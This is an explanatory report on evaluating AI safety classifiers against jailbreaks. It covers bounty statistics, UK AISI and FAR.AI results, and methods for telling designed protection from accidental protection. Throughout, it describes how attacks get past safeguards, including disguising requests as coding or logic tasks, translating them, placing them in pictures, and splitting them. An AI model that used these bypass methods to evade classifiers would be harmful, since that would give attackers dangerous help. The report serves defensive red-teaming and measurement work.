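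The third system was a cascade. Its first classifier examined all traffic and used about a third as much compute per check as its second, which examined only about 10% of traffic. If one check by the second classifier uses 1 unit of compute, the average exchange used $1/3 + 0.1$, or about 0.43 units, and the first classifier accounted for 77% of that. The fourth system replaced the first classifier with a probe, which uses almost no compute. It sent 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, so the average exchange used about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth as much as in the third system.

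Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the model to answer at least six of eight target questions with answers that score at least half as high on the rubric as those of a model without safeguards.

| | Input and output classifiers | Exchange classifier | Two-stage cascade | Probe with second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
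| High-risk findings | 13 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Attempts | 695,000 | 226,000 | 569,000 | 198,000 |
| Findings per thousand attempts | 0.0187 | 0.0089 | 0.0088 | 0.0051 |
| Computing cost, first system = 100% | 100% | 150% | 27.8% | 3.5% |
| Flag rate on live traffic | 0.073% | 0.038% | 0.036% | 0.050% |

The paper concludes that the last system is the most robust of the four, since it has the lowest rate of findings. It also has the longest minimum discovery time, at 30 hours. The comparison of minimum times is weak because the quickest of 13 discoveries will usually be quicker than a single discovery, even if the two systems are equally hard to break.

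The other discovery times can't be read as a trend either. Four attacks on the first system got answers to all eight questions at half detail, and took 27 hours on average. The only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. For the cascade, the published average of 33 hours covers all five high-risk findings, whether or not they got answers to every question. The testers reported all these times themselves.

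### How strong is the evidence of improvement?

The rate of findings fell by almost three quarters between the first system and the last, but the last rate is based on a single finding, and a second one would have doubled it.

The paper gives no intervals for its rates. The figures in the next table were calculated for this report from the paper's rounded counts. The third column shows the average number of findings expected in each round at the first system's rate, and the last column shows the probability of getting as few findings as testers did, or fewer, by chance at that rate.

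| System | 95% interval, findings per thousand attempts | Expected at the first system's rate | Chance of so few |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 0.010 to 0.032 | | |
| Exchange classifier | 0.001 to 0.032 | 4.2 | 21% |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.003 to 0.021 | 10.6 | 5% |
| Probe with second stage | 0.0001 to 0.028 | 3.7 | 12% |

The intervals for the first and last systems overlap over most of their length. Overlap alone doesn't rule out a real difference, so the last column is the better guide. For the final system, the expected number of findings is $198 \times 0.0187 \approx 3.7$, and the chance of one or none is

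$$e^{-3.7}(1+3.7) \approx 0.12$$

Even this calculation slightly favours the new system, because it treats the old rate as exactly known when it was estimated from only 13 findings. Allowing for the uncertainty in the old rate raises the probability to about 15%. The result suggests an improvement, but chance could easily have produced it.

The absence of universal jailbreaks is even weaker evidence. Red-teamers found four in 695,000 attempts on the first system. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 1.1 on average, and 32% of rounds that size would produce none.

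The evidence is better if we pool the three systems that use exchange classifiers. Together they had eight high-risk findings in 993,000 attempts, against 13 in 695,000 for the old pair. If the underlying rates were the same, a gap at least this unusual would appear about 7% of the time. Pooling after seeing the results is not ideal, but the pooled result supports the paper's main design argument, that a classifier should judge an answer together with its prompt. It doesn't support the claim that the last system is the most robust of the three. If that system had the same rate of high-risk findings as the cascade, its round would still have produced at most one 48% of the time.

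That last comparison is more useful as a check on whether cutting costs weakened the safeguards. Anthropic made them about eight times cheaper, and 198,000 attempts gave no sign that they had become weaker. They could still be weaker, because the upper end of the interval is about three times the cascade's rate. A developer that cuts costs should decide in advance how much robustness it would accept losing, then run enough attempts to rule out a larger loss.

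### What else changed between the rounds

The rounds also differed in ways unrelated to the classifiers. Before testing the cascade, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers the old questions with their grading rubrics, and stopped charging queries against a limited credit. The company raised the top reward to $35,000, paid less for attacks that answered fewer questions, and multiplied the reward by 1.05 for each answer with at least 75% of an unguarded model's detail. These rules also applied to the final system.

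Some of these changes would increase the rate of findings and others would reduce it, so the net effect is unclear. Practice questions and a bigger prize should help testers succeed. Free queries encourage careless attempts, which make the rate look lower. Smaller payments for partial success may discourage testers from reporting an attack that gets six questions answered, even though six is enough for a high-risk finding.

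The guarded model changed too. Cunningham and colleagues don't expect this to have affected the first comparison much, because earlier work found that a system's robustness depended mainly on its classifiers. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) partly supports this. In a public contest with models from six providers, a model's score on a hard science test explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well it resisted attacks ($R^2 = 0.097$), and more capable models were only slightly harder to attack. But two models can differ in their refusal training as well as their capability, so the change could still have affected the comparison.

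The cascade's count of five findings also leaves out the universal jailbreaks that experts found outside the bounty. These appear only in a footnote and aren't included in the paper's main measure. The paper thanks UK AISI, its American counterpart CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI for attacking various versions of the system, but it doesn't report what each of them found, so a reader can't tell whether specialists attacked one version harder than another.

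The two measures in the table that don't concern robustness need similar care. The paper's summary contrasts the final flag rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for a prototype in 2025. The first system in the table flagged 0.073%, so the improvement over that system is about a third. The final system also flags nearly 40% more traffic than the cascade did. The systems guarded different models at different times, so part of any difference may come from the users. An average over all traffic can also hide a burden on one group, such as biologists. In offline tests, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did.

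The 3.5% compute figure is relative to the first set of classifiers, not to the compute used to run the guarded model. Design accounts for only part of the saving. Compute fell 5.4-fold between the exchange classifier and the cascade, and the updated second-stage classifier alone accounts for a factor of three.

A developer could avoid most of these problems by testing the old and new systems side by side. It would randomly assign testers from one pool to the two systems, without telling them which system they had. Both groups would work in the same weeks, with the same questions and payments.

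Even this design requires a very large number of attempts when events are this rare. By a standard approximation, a developer would need about 2.5 million attempts on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the first system's rate of high-risk findings, and about 8 million to detect a halving of its rate of universal jailbreaks. All four rounds together had about 1.7 million. It makes sense to also compare a more common outcome, such as how many target questions each tester's best attack gets the system to answer. Replaying the same recorded attacks against both versions also helps because it removes differences between testers, though it can't show how people would adapt to the new system.

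### UK AISI's attack times

UK AISI uses a simpler measure, the time its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its trends report compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed about 10 minutes to find a method that got the first model to answer biological misuse requests, while the same task took more than seven hours on the second. The two methods had success rates of 98% and 89%.

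This result compares two models on one subject, though the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes it more broadly, as a roughly forty-fold improvement "between model generations". In other UK AISI results, experts testing a single model took about five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse but 10 minutes for another kind of misuse, so an evaluator could produce a thirty-fold "improvement" just by changing the questions.

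The 10 minutes on the older model also exclude the time someone else spent discovering the weakness, which was already public when the expert used it. The newer model required a novel attack, so the ratio partly compares the time needed to apply a known method with the time needed to invent one. Defenders still gain a lot by blocking public methods, because most attackers can copy a method far more easily than they can invent one.

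Chance is a less convincing explanation here than in Anthropic's rounds, even though there is only one time for each model. If the two models were equally hard to break, and discovery times varied as widely as random waiting times do, a ratio of 42 or more in this direction would occur about 2% of the time. But UK AISI presents this pair as an example after testing more than 30 systems, and a ratio this large is more likely to appear somewhere among many pairs.

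In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about UK AISI's work, Xander Davies called attack time a "pretty rough metric" and said his team was looking for better ones. He also said the attackers improve whenever the defenders do. A more experienced team with better tools will break a given model sooner, so rising attack times may understate how much the safeguards have improved. UK AISI had still broken every system it had tested.

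More recently, the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had identified, including requests to an agent that works through several steps. That is much longer than the 10 minutes for non-biological misuse in the earlier report, which names neither the model nor the kind of misuse, so the two times can't establish a trend.

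OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, and a configuration problem kept UK AISI from checking the final setup. The six-hour figure therefore applies to the version before these updates, and a record of attack times should leave the entry for the released version blank until someone has tested it.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, runs the same attacks against different models. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, that can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. In June and July 2026, they ran both sets against the leading models of four companies.

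The test set had 72 requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Running every attack on every request would have been too expensive, so the attacks went through three stages. An attack had to succeed on at least four of eight requests in a domain, then on half of another 24, and finally on 75% of all 72. An attack that passed the last stage in at least one domain counted as universal.

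| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built attacks | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Cost per universal jailbreak, random search | $58 | $278 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

The first two models were clearly easier to break than the others. Rounds that found no jailbreaks are harder to interpret. The rule of three suits random draws from a defined pool much better than it suits a human round. With no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 draws, it puts their share of the pool at about 0.3% at most. In a pool of 100 million, that could still be as many as 300,000 working attacks.

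The $14,200 bound also comes from the rule of three. When a search finds nothing, the money spent can't be divided by the number of finds, so the researchers divide by three, the most finds one could reasonably have expected from such a search. Their full formula also discounts near-duplicate attacks and includes the cost of confirming that an attack is reliable. The bound is the same wherever a search found nothing, including biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it can't be used to rank those models or domains.

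The estimated cost of an attack depends heavily on what the attacker is assumed to do. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 for cyber jailbreaks on Grok 4.5. The technical report gives $206 for an attacker who screens candidates cheaply before confirming one, and $954 for an attacker who tests every candidate in full. All of these figures assume the attacker has FAR.AI's tools, which a real attacker would have to build or do without. The announcement also describes the $58 attack as working across every domain, but the technical report requires success in only one. Random search found no universal biology jailbreak on any of the four models.

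That biology result may partly reflect the grading. A response counted as harmful only if all three automated graders passed it. When Timm and colleagues compared the graders with human reviewers on 600 responses, the graders missed 23.6% of real successes overall and 33% in biology. If the misses were spread evenly across attacks, a biology attack that worked every time would score about 67% and fail the 75% test. The spread can't have been completely even, since ten expert-built attacks on the older Grok 4.3 did pass in biology. Still, the empty biology column doesn't prove that the safeguards are strong. Grading errors are less likely to explain the zeros on Claude and GPT, because human reviewers found no successful attack among 200 responses from two earlier models in those families.

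Testing two versions of a model with the same attacks makes it easier to spot uneven progress. Expert-built attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, the newer model had a similar number or more. A company that tested only biology could therefore have announced an improvement that didn't extend to other domains, such as cyber.

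FAR.AI published the attack collection as part of its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet the standard, a model needs reasonable, up-to-date defences so that no known or easily found version of these attacks reliably gets dangerous help. FAR.AI argues that a model that fails has weaknesses other companies have already learned to prevent. It doesn't claim that a model that passes is free of weaknesses, and its announcement calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The attacks are static, meaning they don't adapt to the model's answers, while the attacks that work best against the strongest systems tend to be adaptive.

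Other testers have already found universal jailbreaks for models with no failures on the leaderboard. FAR.AI found none for GPT-5.5, but UK AISI had developed one in six hours, possibly against an earlier configuration. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports another that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard is probably most useful to developers as an entry test before a round with paid experts. If random combinations of public techniques still work, there is little point in paying people to find something subtler.

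A fixed set of attacks also can't measure further improvement once a model resists all of them. The July results predate GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol already resisted all 1,500 attacks, so running them on Astra could show that it was less robust, but not that it was more robust. Measuring an improvement would require running harder attacks against both models.

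## Telling designed protection from protection that happens to hold

None of FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks was a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but a count of failures doesn't show why each attack failed. A classifier may have blocked it, the model may have refused it, or the model may have misunderstood it and written something useless. Each of these lowers the attack success rate by the same amount, but the next model update may remove the misunderstanding and leave the classifier in place.

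Protection is designed when an attack is blocked by a mechanism that somebody built for that threat and tested against it. It is incidental when the attack fails because of something that nobody built, tested or undertook to maintain. These labels are descriptive, and the closest established terms come from the chemical industry. According to GE Vernova's *Safeguards and IPLs*, the documentation for a risk-analysis program, a "safeguard" counts as an "independent protection layer" only if it meets every item on a checklist.

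Whether protection counts as designed or incidental depends on what the developer claims. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests written inside pictures and tests that training. The model's refusals are then designed protection, but they are incidental to a claim that the classifier protects the picture channel.

### How an attack can fail by accident

In the simplest case, the model refuses a request that the classifier never received. The user gets a refusal whether the model or the classifier stops the request, so the missing coverage goes unnoticed until a more compliant model replaces the current one.

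An attack may also fail because the model is too weak to follow a disguised request, or because the attacker's own tools fail. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried disguising requests by having a model translate them into classical Chinese. The translating model refused to produce about a quarter of the translations. In one case it mistranslated a pesticide as a sunshade, so the target model wrote about parasols. A better translator would remove that protection without any change to the target.

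If an assistant rejects video because nobody has written the code to read it, attacks by video also fail, but only until the company adds the feature. Other attacks fail because the tester lacks information, such as how much of a conversation the classifier receives. A leak, a published paper or enough trial queries could reveal it.

Some attacks recorded as failures actually succeeded. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a study of several defences tested side by side, the main grader refused to grade 240 of 8,003 responses. A second grader judged 167 of those to be successful attacks. Counting the refusals as failed attacks would have understated attack success by 7 to 9 percentage points per defence. A developer should settle these cases before asking what protected the system.

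For the real failures, four checks help to distinguish designed protection from accidental protection. The developer identifies which component made each block, switches components off one at a time, varies the attack while keeping its meaning, and asks what change would remove the protection. The order matters because the first check needs only stored logs, while the later ones need new tests or a forecast.

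### Attribute each block to a component

Published results often combine the effects of the classifier and the model. *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) defines attack success as how often a jailbreak gets past both the guardrail and the target model. A low figure could therefore be due mostly to the guardrail or mostly to the model.

Zhang and colleagues separate the two kinds of protection using responses that an evaluator has already stored. In their set-up, an input classifier checks each request before it reaches the model. When the classifier blocks a request, the system returns a fixed refusal message without querying the model, so no response can be both a block and a model refusal. They count the blocks by searching for that exact message, then use a language model to identify refusals among the other responses. Searching for similar wording instead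 would wrongly credit the classifier with some of the model's refusals.

If $b$ is the number of blocks and $r$ the number of model refusals, the classifier's share is

$$\frac{b}{b+r}$$

They applied this to WildGuard, a text-only classifier, in front of two open models, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B. Each test used 100 harmful requests. In two of the three settings below, the attacker disguised the request as a coding task or a formal logic problem.

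| What the classifier received | Blocks | Model refusals | Classifier's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, with the request in a picture | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28 to 30 | 34 to 44 | 41% to 45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

An ordinary results table would present all three settings in the same way. The middle row is the realistic setting for typed attacks, and there the model refused more attacks than the classifier blocked.

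The researchers chose this analysis after collecting the data, which is a reason for caution. They then registered predictions and tested them on 20 new combinations of conditions, and the predictions held. A second full round of data collection also gave similar shares.

A refusal may still contain harmful material. On InternVL3 with the coding disguise, the classifier blocked 28 requests and the model refused 34, but 13 of those refusals also gave some harmful help. Another 35 responses were harmful without any refusal, and three were neither harmful nor refusals. Attack success was therefore 48%, although the system had apparently blocked or refused 62 of the 100 requests. The log should have separate entries for blocks, clean refusals, refusals with harmful content, harmful answers and everything else. The last group should be checked closely because it includes cases where the model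 misunderstood the request.

Exact matching works only for someone who knows what message the system sends. Outside testers need help from the developer, such as the field in Anthropic's API that names the classifier responsible. Without it, they can try to infer the source. Zhang and colleagues cite a method by Hackett and Garraghan that distinguishes blocks from refusals by status codes, response times and wording. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.98 out of 1. The method first has to learn how a particular system responds, so a tester can't assume the same accuracy on a new one.

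### When the test gives the classifier the undisguised request

The 99% share in the table can't occur in deployment. A benchmark record may contain both a plain harmful request and the disguised version that the attacker sends. If the test software passes the plain version to the classifier and the disguised version to the model, the classifier's task is easier than it would be in a real attack.

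Testing a defence on the plain request instead of what the attacker sent makes it look much better than it is. WildGuard reduced attack success by 9 to 20 percentage points when it received what the attacker sent, and the reduction was statistically significant in three of four settings. When it received the plain request, the apparent reduction was 38 to 59 points.

ECSO, another defence the paper tested, has the model check whether its own answer is harmful. If the model classifies the answer as harmful, ECSO has it describe the attached picture and write a new answer from that description. When these later steps used the plain request, adding an unrelated picture to one attack on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite seemed to cut the attack's success rate by 63 points. When they used the attacker's text instead, the reduction was three points and not significant.

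Giving the plain request only to the step that writes ECSO's new answer cut attack success by 18 and 26 points in the two settings where the overall effect was large. There was no significant difference when only the step that judges whether an answer is harmful received it, although the researchers had predicted that the plain request would mainly improve this judgement. The model was now answering a plain request, which is easier to refuse, so the test had partly replaced the attack with a weaker one.

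A third defence, SemanticSmooth, answers several reworded versions of a prompt and takes a vote among the answers. The error hardly changed its results because the plain request affected only the vote, and all the candidate answers came from the disguised prompt.

The original ECSO code has a single prompt field for every step, so someone adapting it could make this mistake without noticing. Zhang and colleagues also examined four other sets of test code and a widely used benchmark, which stores both versions side by side without marking which is which. They found no published result that the error had inflated, so their evidence points to a risk in the tools rather than to widespread false results. A developer can guard against the error by storing the two versions under clearly different names and logging the exact input to each classifier.

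### Switch components off one at a time

Attribution identifies which component stopped an attack, but another component might have stopped it too. WildGuard blocked all 100 harmful requests sent as plain typed text, so it accounted for 100% of the blocks on both models. With WildGuard off, 5% of attacks succeeded on InternVL3 and 45% on Pixtral, so its 100 blocks prevented five successful attacks on InternVL3 and 45 on Pixtral.

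The tester should run the same inputs with the classifier switched off, to measure the model's own contribution, and with the model replaced by a helpful-only version, to measure the classifier's. If an attack fails in both runs, either component alone could have stopped it. If it fails even with every safeguard off, the tester can't credit the safeguards and should find out whether the model understood the request.

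A second-stage classifier needs a test on what the first stage misses. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) presents a defence with separate input and output stages. Its evaluation tests the output stage only on jailbreaks that got past the input stage and drew an unsafe answer. If the first stage misses a share $m$ of attacks and the second catches a share $d$ of those, the share that gets through is

$$m(1-d)$$

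If the input stage misses 20% of attacks and the output stage catches 70% of those, 6% get through. The 70% may no longer hold after the developer retrains the input stage, because a different set of attacks will then reach the output stage.

Robots provide another reason to measure bypass and harm separately. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) reports how often an attack bypasses a guardrail and, separately, how often it leads to the hazardous outcome. An attack that bypasses the guardrail but causes no hazard may have failed because the planning model refused or because the robot was too clumsy to carry out the task. Better hardware would remove the protection that comes from clumsiness, but not the refusal.

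Comparing complete responses with a component on and off can reveal that it never ran. ECSO, for example, runs its checks only if the user attaches a picture. Each of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's 100 responses to one typed attack was identical with ECSO on and off. The measured success rates still differed, at 68% and 69%, because the grader scored identical responses inconsistently.

A company that builds on someone else's model may be relying on a supplier's filter that it can't switch off and that the supplier can change at any time. When Zhang and colleagues sent the coding disguise to Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic's own filter returned an empty response for 82% to 93% of the prompts, whichever defence they were testing. They excluded those results from their analysis of ECSO because so few attacks succeeded that there was almost nothing left to reduce.

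Defences that seem plausible can contribute very little on their own. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, attacks still succeeded 75% of the time when a prompt urged the target model to refuse, compared with 3% when a separate guard model was used.

### Vary the attack but keep its meaning

A block that depends on the meaning of a request should usually survive a change of wording, language or channel, while a small change may remove one that depends on an incidental detail of its form. Zhang and colleagues tested this by sending plain harmful requests as typed text and then as ordinary writing in a picture. They used no code or disguise, so concealment couldn't explain a missed request.

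They repeated the test with two sets of harmless requests. The "hard" set contains requests chosen because they look harmful, and the other represents ordinary use. The table gives the number blocked out of 100.

| Classifier and channel | Harmful | Hard harmless | Ordinary harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, typed | 100 | 78 | 13 |
| WildGuard, picture | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3, typed | 81 | 10 | 1 |
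| Llama Guard 3, picture | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GuardReasoner-VL, typed | 99 | 76 | 14 |
| GuardReasoner-VL, picture | 99 | 81 | 11 |

The two text-only classifiers blocked none of the 300 picture requests, harmful or harmless. The test software had removed the picture before calling them, so they had nothing to classify. A new threshold or more training on text wouldn't help. In a coverage table, the correct entry for picture requests is "not covered".

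GuardReasoner-VL accepts pictures and blocked 99 harmful requests in each channel. The harmless controls confirm that it wasn't blocking every picture, but it did block 11 of the 100 ordinary harmless picture requests. A developer who used it would close the gap in coverage but exceed any reasonable limit on false positives.

InternVL3's own refusals almost hid the gap between the classifiers. With GuardReasoner-VL in front of the model, all 100 picture requests were stopped. The classifier blocked 99 and the model refused the other one. With either text-only classifier, 91 requests were stopped, but the model refused all 91 itself and the classifier blocked none.

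The count of 91 refusals also needs some caution, because the paper reports only 75 on the same picture requests with no classifier. The classifier blocked nothing and passed on every input unchanged, so it can't have caused the other 16. The difference must come from variation between runs or in the grading. Attack success barely changed, from 8% without a classifier to 7% or 9% with one. The exact counts of blocks are more reliable than the counts of refusals, which depend on a model's judgement.

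Pixtral gave a very different result. The picture attacks succeeded 60% of the time without a classifier, 59% with WildGuard, 61% with Llama Guard 3 and 2% with GuardReasoner-VL. A developer who had tested WildGuard only with InternVL3 might have approved it for pictures, switched to Pixtral later and had almost no protection against picture attacks.

Protection that holds when testers vary the attack isn't necessarily designed, because a weak model may fail to follow all ten versions of a disguise for the same reason. Testers should also confirm that each variant keeps the original meaning, or they may repeat the parasol mistake in another language.

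### Ask what change would remove the protection

For the remaining check, the developer writes down the future change most likely to make each failed attack succeed, such as a more capable model, support for a new file type, a published description of the classifier or a change at a supplier. Product managers should help because they know which features are due, while security staff may not know, for example, that the company plans to accept video next month.

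Protection that comes from an attack making the model less capable is especially likely to disappear. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, using two attacks that split requests into pieces and disguised the answers. Both attacks had been effective against Anthropic's earlier classifiers. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other.

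The questions are multiple choice with four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Without an attack, Opus 4 scored 49.2 percentage points above guessing. That lead fell to 7.3 points (about 15% of the original) under the more damaging attack and to 24 points (about 49%) under the milder one. An attacker using the more damaging attack might get past the classifiers but receive advice that was often wrong.

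That difference is a bad sign for anyone relying on lost ability as protection, because both methods got past the classifiers and the loss was not fixed. Cunningham and colleagues warn that attackers can probably develop methods that preserve still more ability. A newer model may also follow the same disguise with fewer mistakes, in which case the developer would weaken the protection by improving the product.

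The result is limited evidence about misuse because it covers only two attacks on one model from 2025, and answering a multiple-choice question is different from writing a reliable laboratory procedure. The effect might be larger for a long procedure, since one wrong step can ruin it. The developer should therefore repeat the measurement on each new model, using harmless tasks that resemble the real concern, such as long technical procedures that experts can check.

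### An earlier case from image classifiers

Researchers studying adversarial examples for image classifiers ran into a similar problem in 2018. An adversarial example is a picture changed too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a classifier give the wrong label. An attacker with a copy of the classifier can calculate its gradient, which indicates how to change each pixel to increase the error. The attacker changes the picture slightly, recalculates the gradient and repeats.

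Some defences made this gradient useless, for example by adding random noise or a processing step with no usable gradient. The search then failed even though the classifier was still easy to fool, an effect called gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six of these completely and one partly, within the limits each paper had set on the attacker. Four of the seven fell to 0% accuracy on attacked pictures.

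One of the two other defences trained the classifier to label adversarial examples correctly. The classifier still had 47% accuracy under attack. That was far from secure, but the protection came from training designed for that threat.

Athalye and colleagues note that some defences broke the gradient on purpose and others unintentionally. They list five warning signs. One is that attackers without access to the classifier's internals do better than attackers with it, even though the second group can use every method available to the first. Another is that random search succeeds where a guided search fails. A third is that giving the attacker more freedom to alter the picture doesn't increase success, which probably means the attack isn't working properly.

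A team testing a safety classifier can look for similar oddities. If testers who have read the design documents find fewer jailbreaks than equally skilled testers who haven't, the documents may have misled them. If scripted variations succeed where experts fail, the experts may be focusing on the wrong part of the system. In both cases, the developer should not be reassured by the failure to find jailbreaks until someone has explained it.

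Other researchers later treated the five signs as a complete test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, objected that the signs don't cover every case, so a defence can pass and still depend on masked gradients. The four checks for safety classifiers can likewise expose known kinds of accidental protection, but passing them doesn't prove that no other kind is present.

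In the 2018 case, gradient masking misled evaluators because their attacks were too weak, and stronger ones exposed it. The picture experiments differ because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, giving a defence the undisguised request inflates its score even when the attack is strong. Hiring better red-teamers won't fix that error, so someone also has to inspect the test software.

### How process engineers decide what counts

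Engineers at chemical plants have long had to decide which safeguards to count. In layer of protection analysis, they estimate how often a dangerous event will start and multiply that by the probability that each protection layer fails when needed. If the event starts once in ten years and each of two layers fails one time in ten, the accident rate is

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001 \text{ per year}$$

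or once in a thousand years. As with stacked classifiers, the multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. The rules for counting layers guard against dependent failures, according to HSL (2016), the laboratory of Britain's workplace safety regulator.

The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, has proposed seven attributes for an independent protection layer. Primatech, a safety consultancy, lists them as independence, functionality, integrity, reliability, auditability, access security and management of change. Functionality includes responding in time, even when other layers have failed. *Is It Really An Independent Protection Layer?* (Dowell, 2010) cites two of the Center's books, from 2001 and 2007, for the required attributes. The Petro Solutions, an engineering website, adds that a layer should address one specific hazardous event and reduce its risk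 at least tenfold.

A model's failure to understand a disguised request does badly on this list. Nobody designed it for a specific threat, and no procedure requires anyone to check it when the model changes. It may also share weaknesses with the model's refusals. A well-tested classifier does better, though the developer still has to show that it doesn't share a vulnerable component with another layer.

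HSE's *Overfill of vapour recovery units* quotes a rule from the international standard for safety systems in process plants. The safety system must not use a device from the ordinary control system if that device's failure could both create the danger and disable the protection, unless an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable. ECSO comes close to breaking this rule when it asks the guarded model to judge its own answer. A disguise that gets the model to write something harmful may also get it to judge the result harmless.

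*Auditing IPLs Using Safety Critical Functions Manuals* observes that engineers normally settle a protection layer's effectiveness and independence during the analysis, but often leave its auditability until someone has to audit it. A team that does the same with a safety classifier may find out a year later that the logs never recorded which component blocked a request.

Plant engineers sometimes count equipment whose main purpose isn't safety toward a plant's protection, but only up to a fixed limit and under stated conditions. For example, Kenexis, a consultancy, describes a limit under which the ordinary control system can be credited with reducing the estimated risk by no more than a factor of ten.

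The admission criteria carry over to AI systems better than the numbers do. Unlike a chemical reaction, people attacking an AI system look for gaps in its protection, and once they find one they can use it repeatedly. Multiplying failure rates measured on old attacks is therefore much less reliable than multiplying the failure rates of valves.

### How much credit to give

One can reasonably object to ignoring incidental protection, because an attack that fails today gives nobody harmful help today, whatever the reason it fails. A developer who ignores this protection will overestimate the current risk and may close a useful channel or spend money on the wrong repair. Designed protection can also fail later, since new jailbreaks can defeat a classifier that passed every test.

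The objection is right about today's risk, but it doesn't justify using the same estimate for next year. Suppose users send 100 harmful requests a month in a certain disguise, no classifier detects them, and the model misunderstands 90. If the developer counts the misunderstandings as protection, it predicts 120 harmful answers in a year. If it doesn't, it predicts 1,200. If a new model arrives after six months and understands every request, the actual total is 660 (60 plus 600). Both predictions are badly wrong, but the first is more dangerous because it is too low. By testing the new model before release, the developer would have learned of the change in time.

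The important difference is that someone has undertaken to maintain designed protection. This suggests that incidental protection should get no credit by default. It can get conditional credit if the developer has measured its effect, named a monitor that would detect its loss before attackers benefited, and named an event that suspends the credit until someone repeats the measurement. The monitor can be a test that runs before each release or a daily check on the live system, but it needs an owner.

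A developer can consider conditional credit when deciding whether to leave a channel open while building proper coverage. The credit shouldn't count toward the pass criterion in the safeguard requirement. If it did, the developer would have little reason to finish the coverage.

The table applies the rule to an invented assistant. The risk record would include the label, monitor and expiry event along with the attack.

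| Failed attack | What stopped it | Label | Credit | Monitor and expiry event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed request for a dangerous procedure | Exchange classifier that testers attacked in the last round | Designed | Full, at the measured rate | Regular retests; expires when the classifier changes |
| The same request written in a picture | Model refusal; the classifier received no text | Incidental | Conditional | 200 picture requests before every release; expires when the model changes |
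| Request in a complex disguise | Model lost track and gave wrong steps | Incidental | None | No test covers the milder disguises attackers may invent |
| Request in a video file | Upload failed because the format is unsupported | Incidental | Conditional | Daily upload test; expires when video support enters a public build |
| Attack that needs the classifier's exact categories | Testers didn't know them | Incidental | None | The developer can't detect a private leak |
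| Request disguised as a coding task | Supplier's filter returned nothing | Incidental | Conditional | Daily replay of 50 requests; expires when the supplier announces a change or the block rate falls |

A developer could dispute some of these entries. For example, a team with a large collection of disguises and a test of how much of the model's ability remains under each one might justify a little credit in the third row for a fixed model, though the GPQA result is a reason to keep that credit small.

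The protection in the video row is the easiest to improve. The developer can replace the accidental upload error with an explicit rule that rejects video, test the rule with renamed and damaged files, and require approval before anyone removes it. The same uploads would still fail, but the block would now be designed protection with somebody responsible for it.

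## Estimating the risk that remains

A developer that knows which mechanisms stopped its testers still doesn't know how much harm the system could do. Suppose the best tester needed 300 hours to get past the safeguards. That is reassuring if hardly anyone with bad intentions would work that long, but much less so if 50 people a year would.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, written by Joshua Clymer, Jonah Weinbaum, Robert Kirk and colleagues in May 2025, describes how to turn such results into an estimate of risk. The developer measures how much the safeguards delay an attacker, then estimates how many attackers would give up before getting past them. The result is an estimate of uplift, the increase in expected harm from making the assistant available. The uplift that remains with all the safeguards in place is the residual risk.

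### An evasion cost curve for each tester

The developer first needs a set of harmful requests that resembles a real attacker's. Clymer and colleagues want it to include requests from each stage of the harmful project, in the proportions an attacker would need. The experts who write the set don't share it with the team building the safeguards. If the real requests are too dangerous to show testers, the developer can use milder ones, but it has to justify the substitution, for example by showing that it trained the safeguards to refuse both kinds equally thoroughly.

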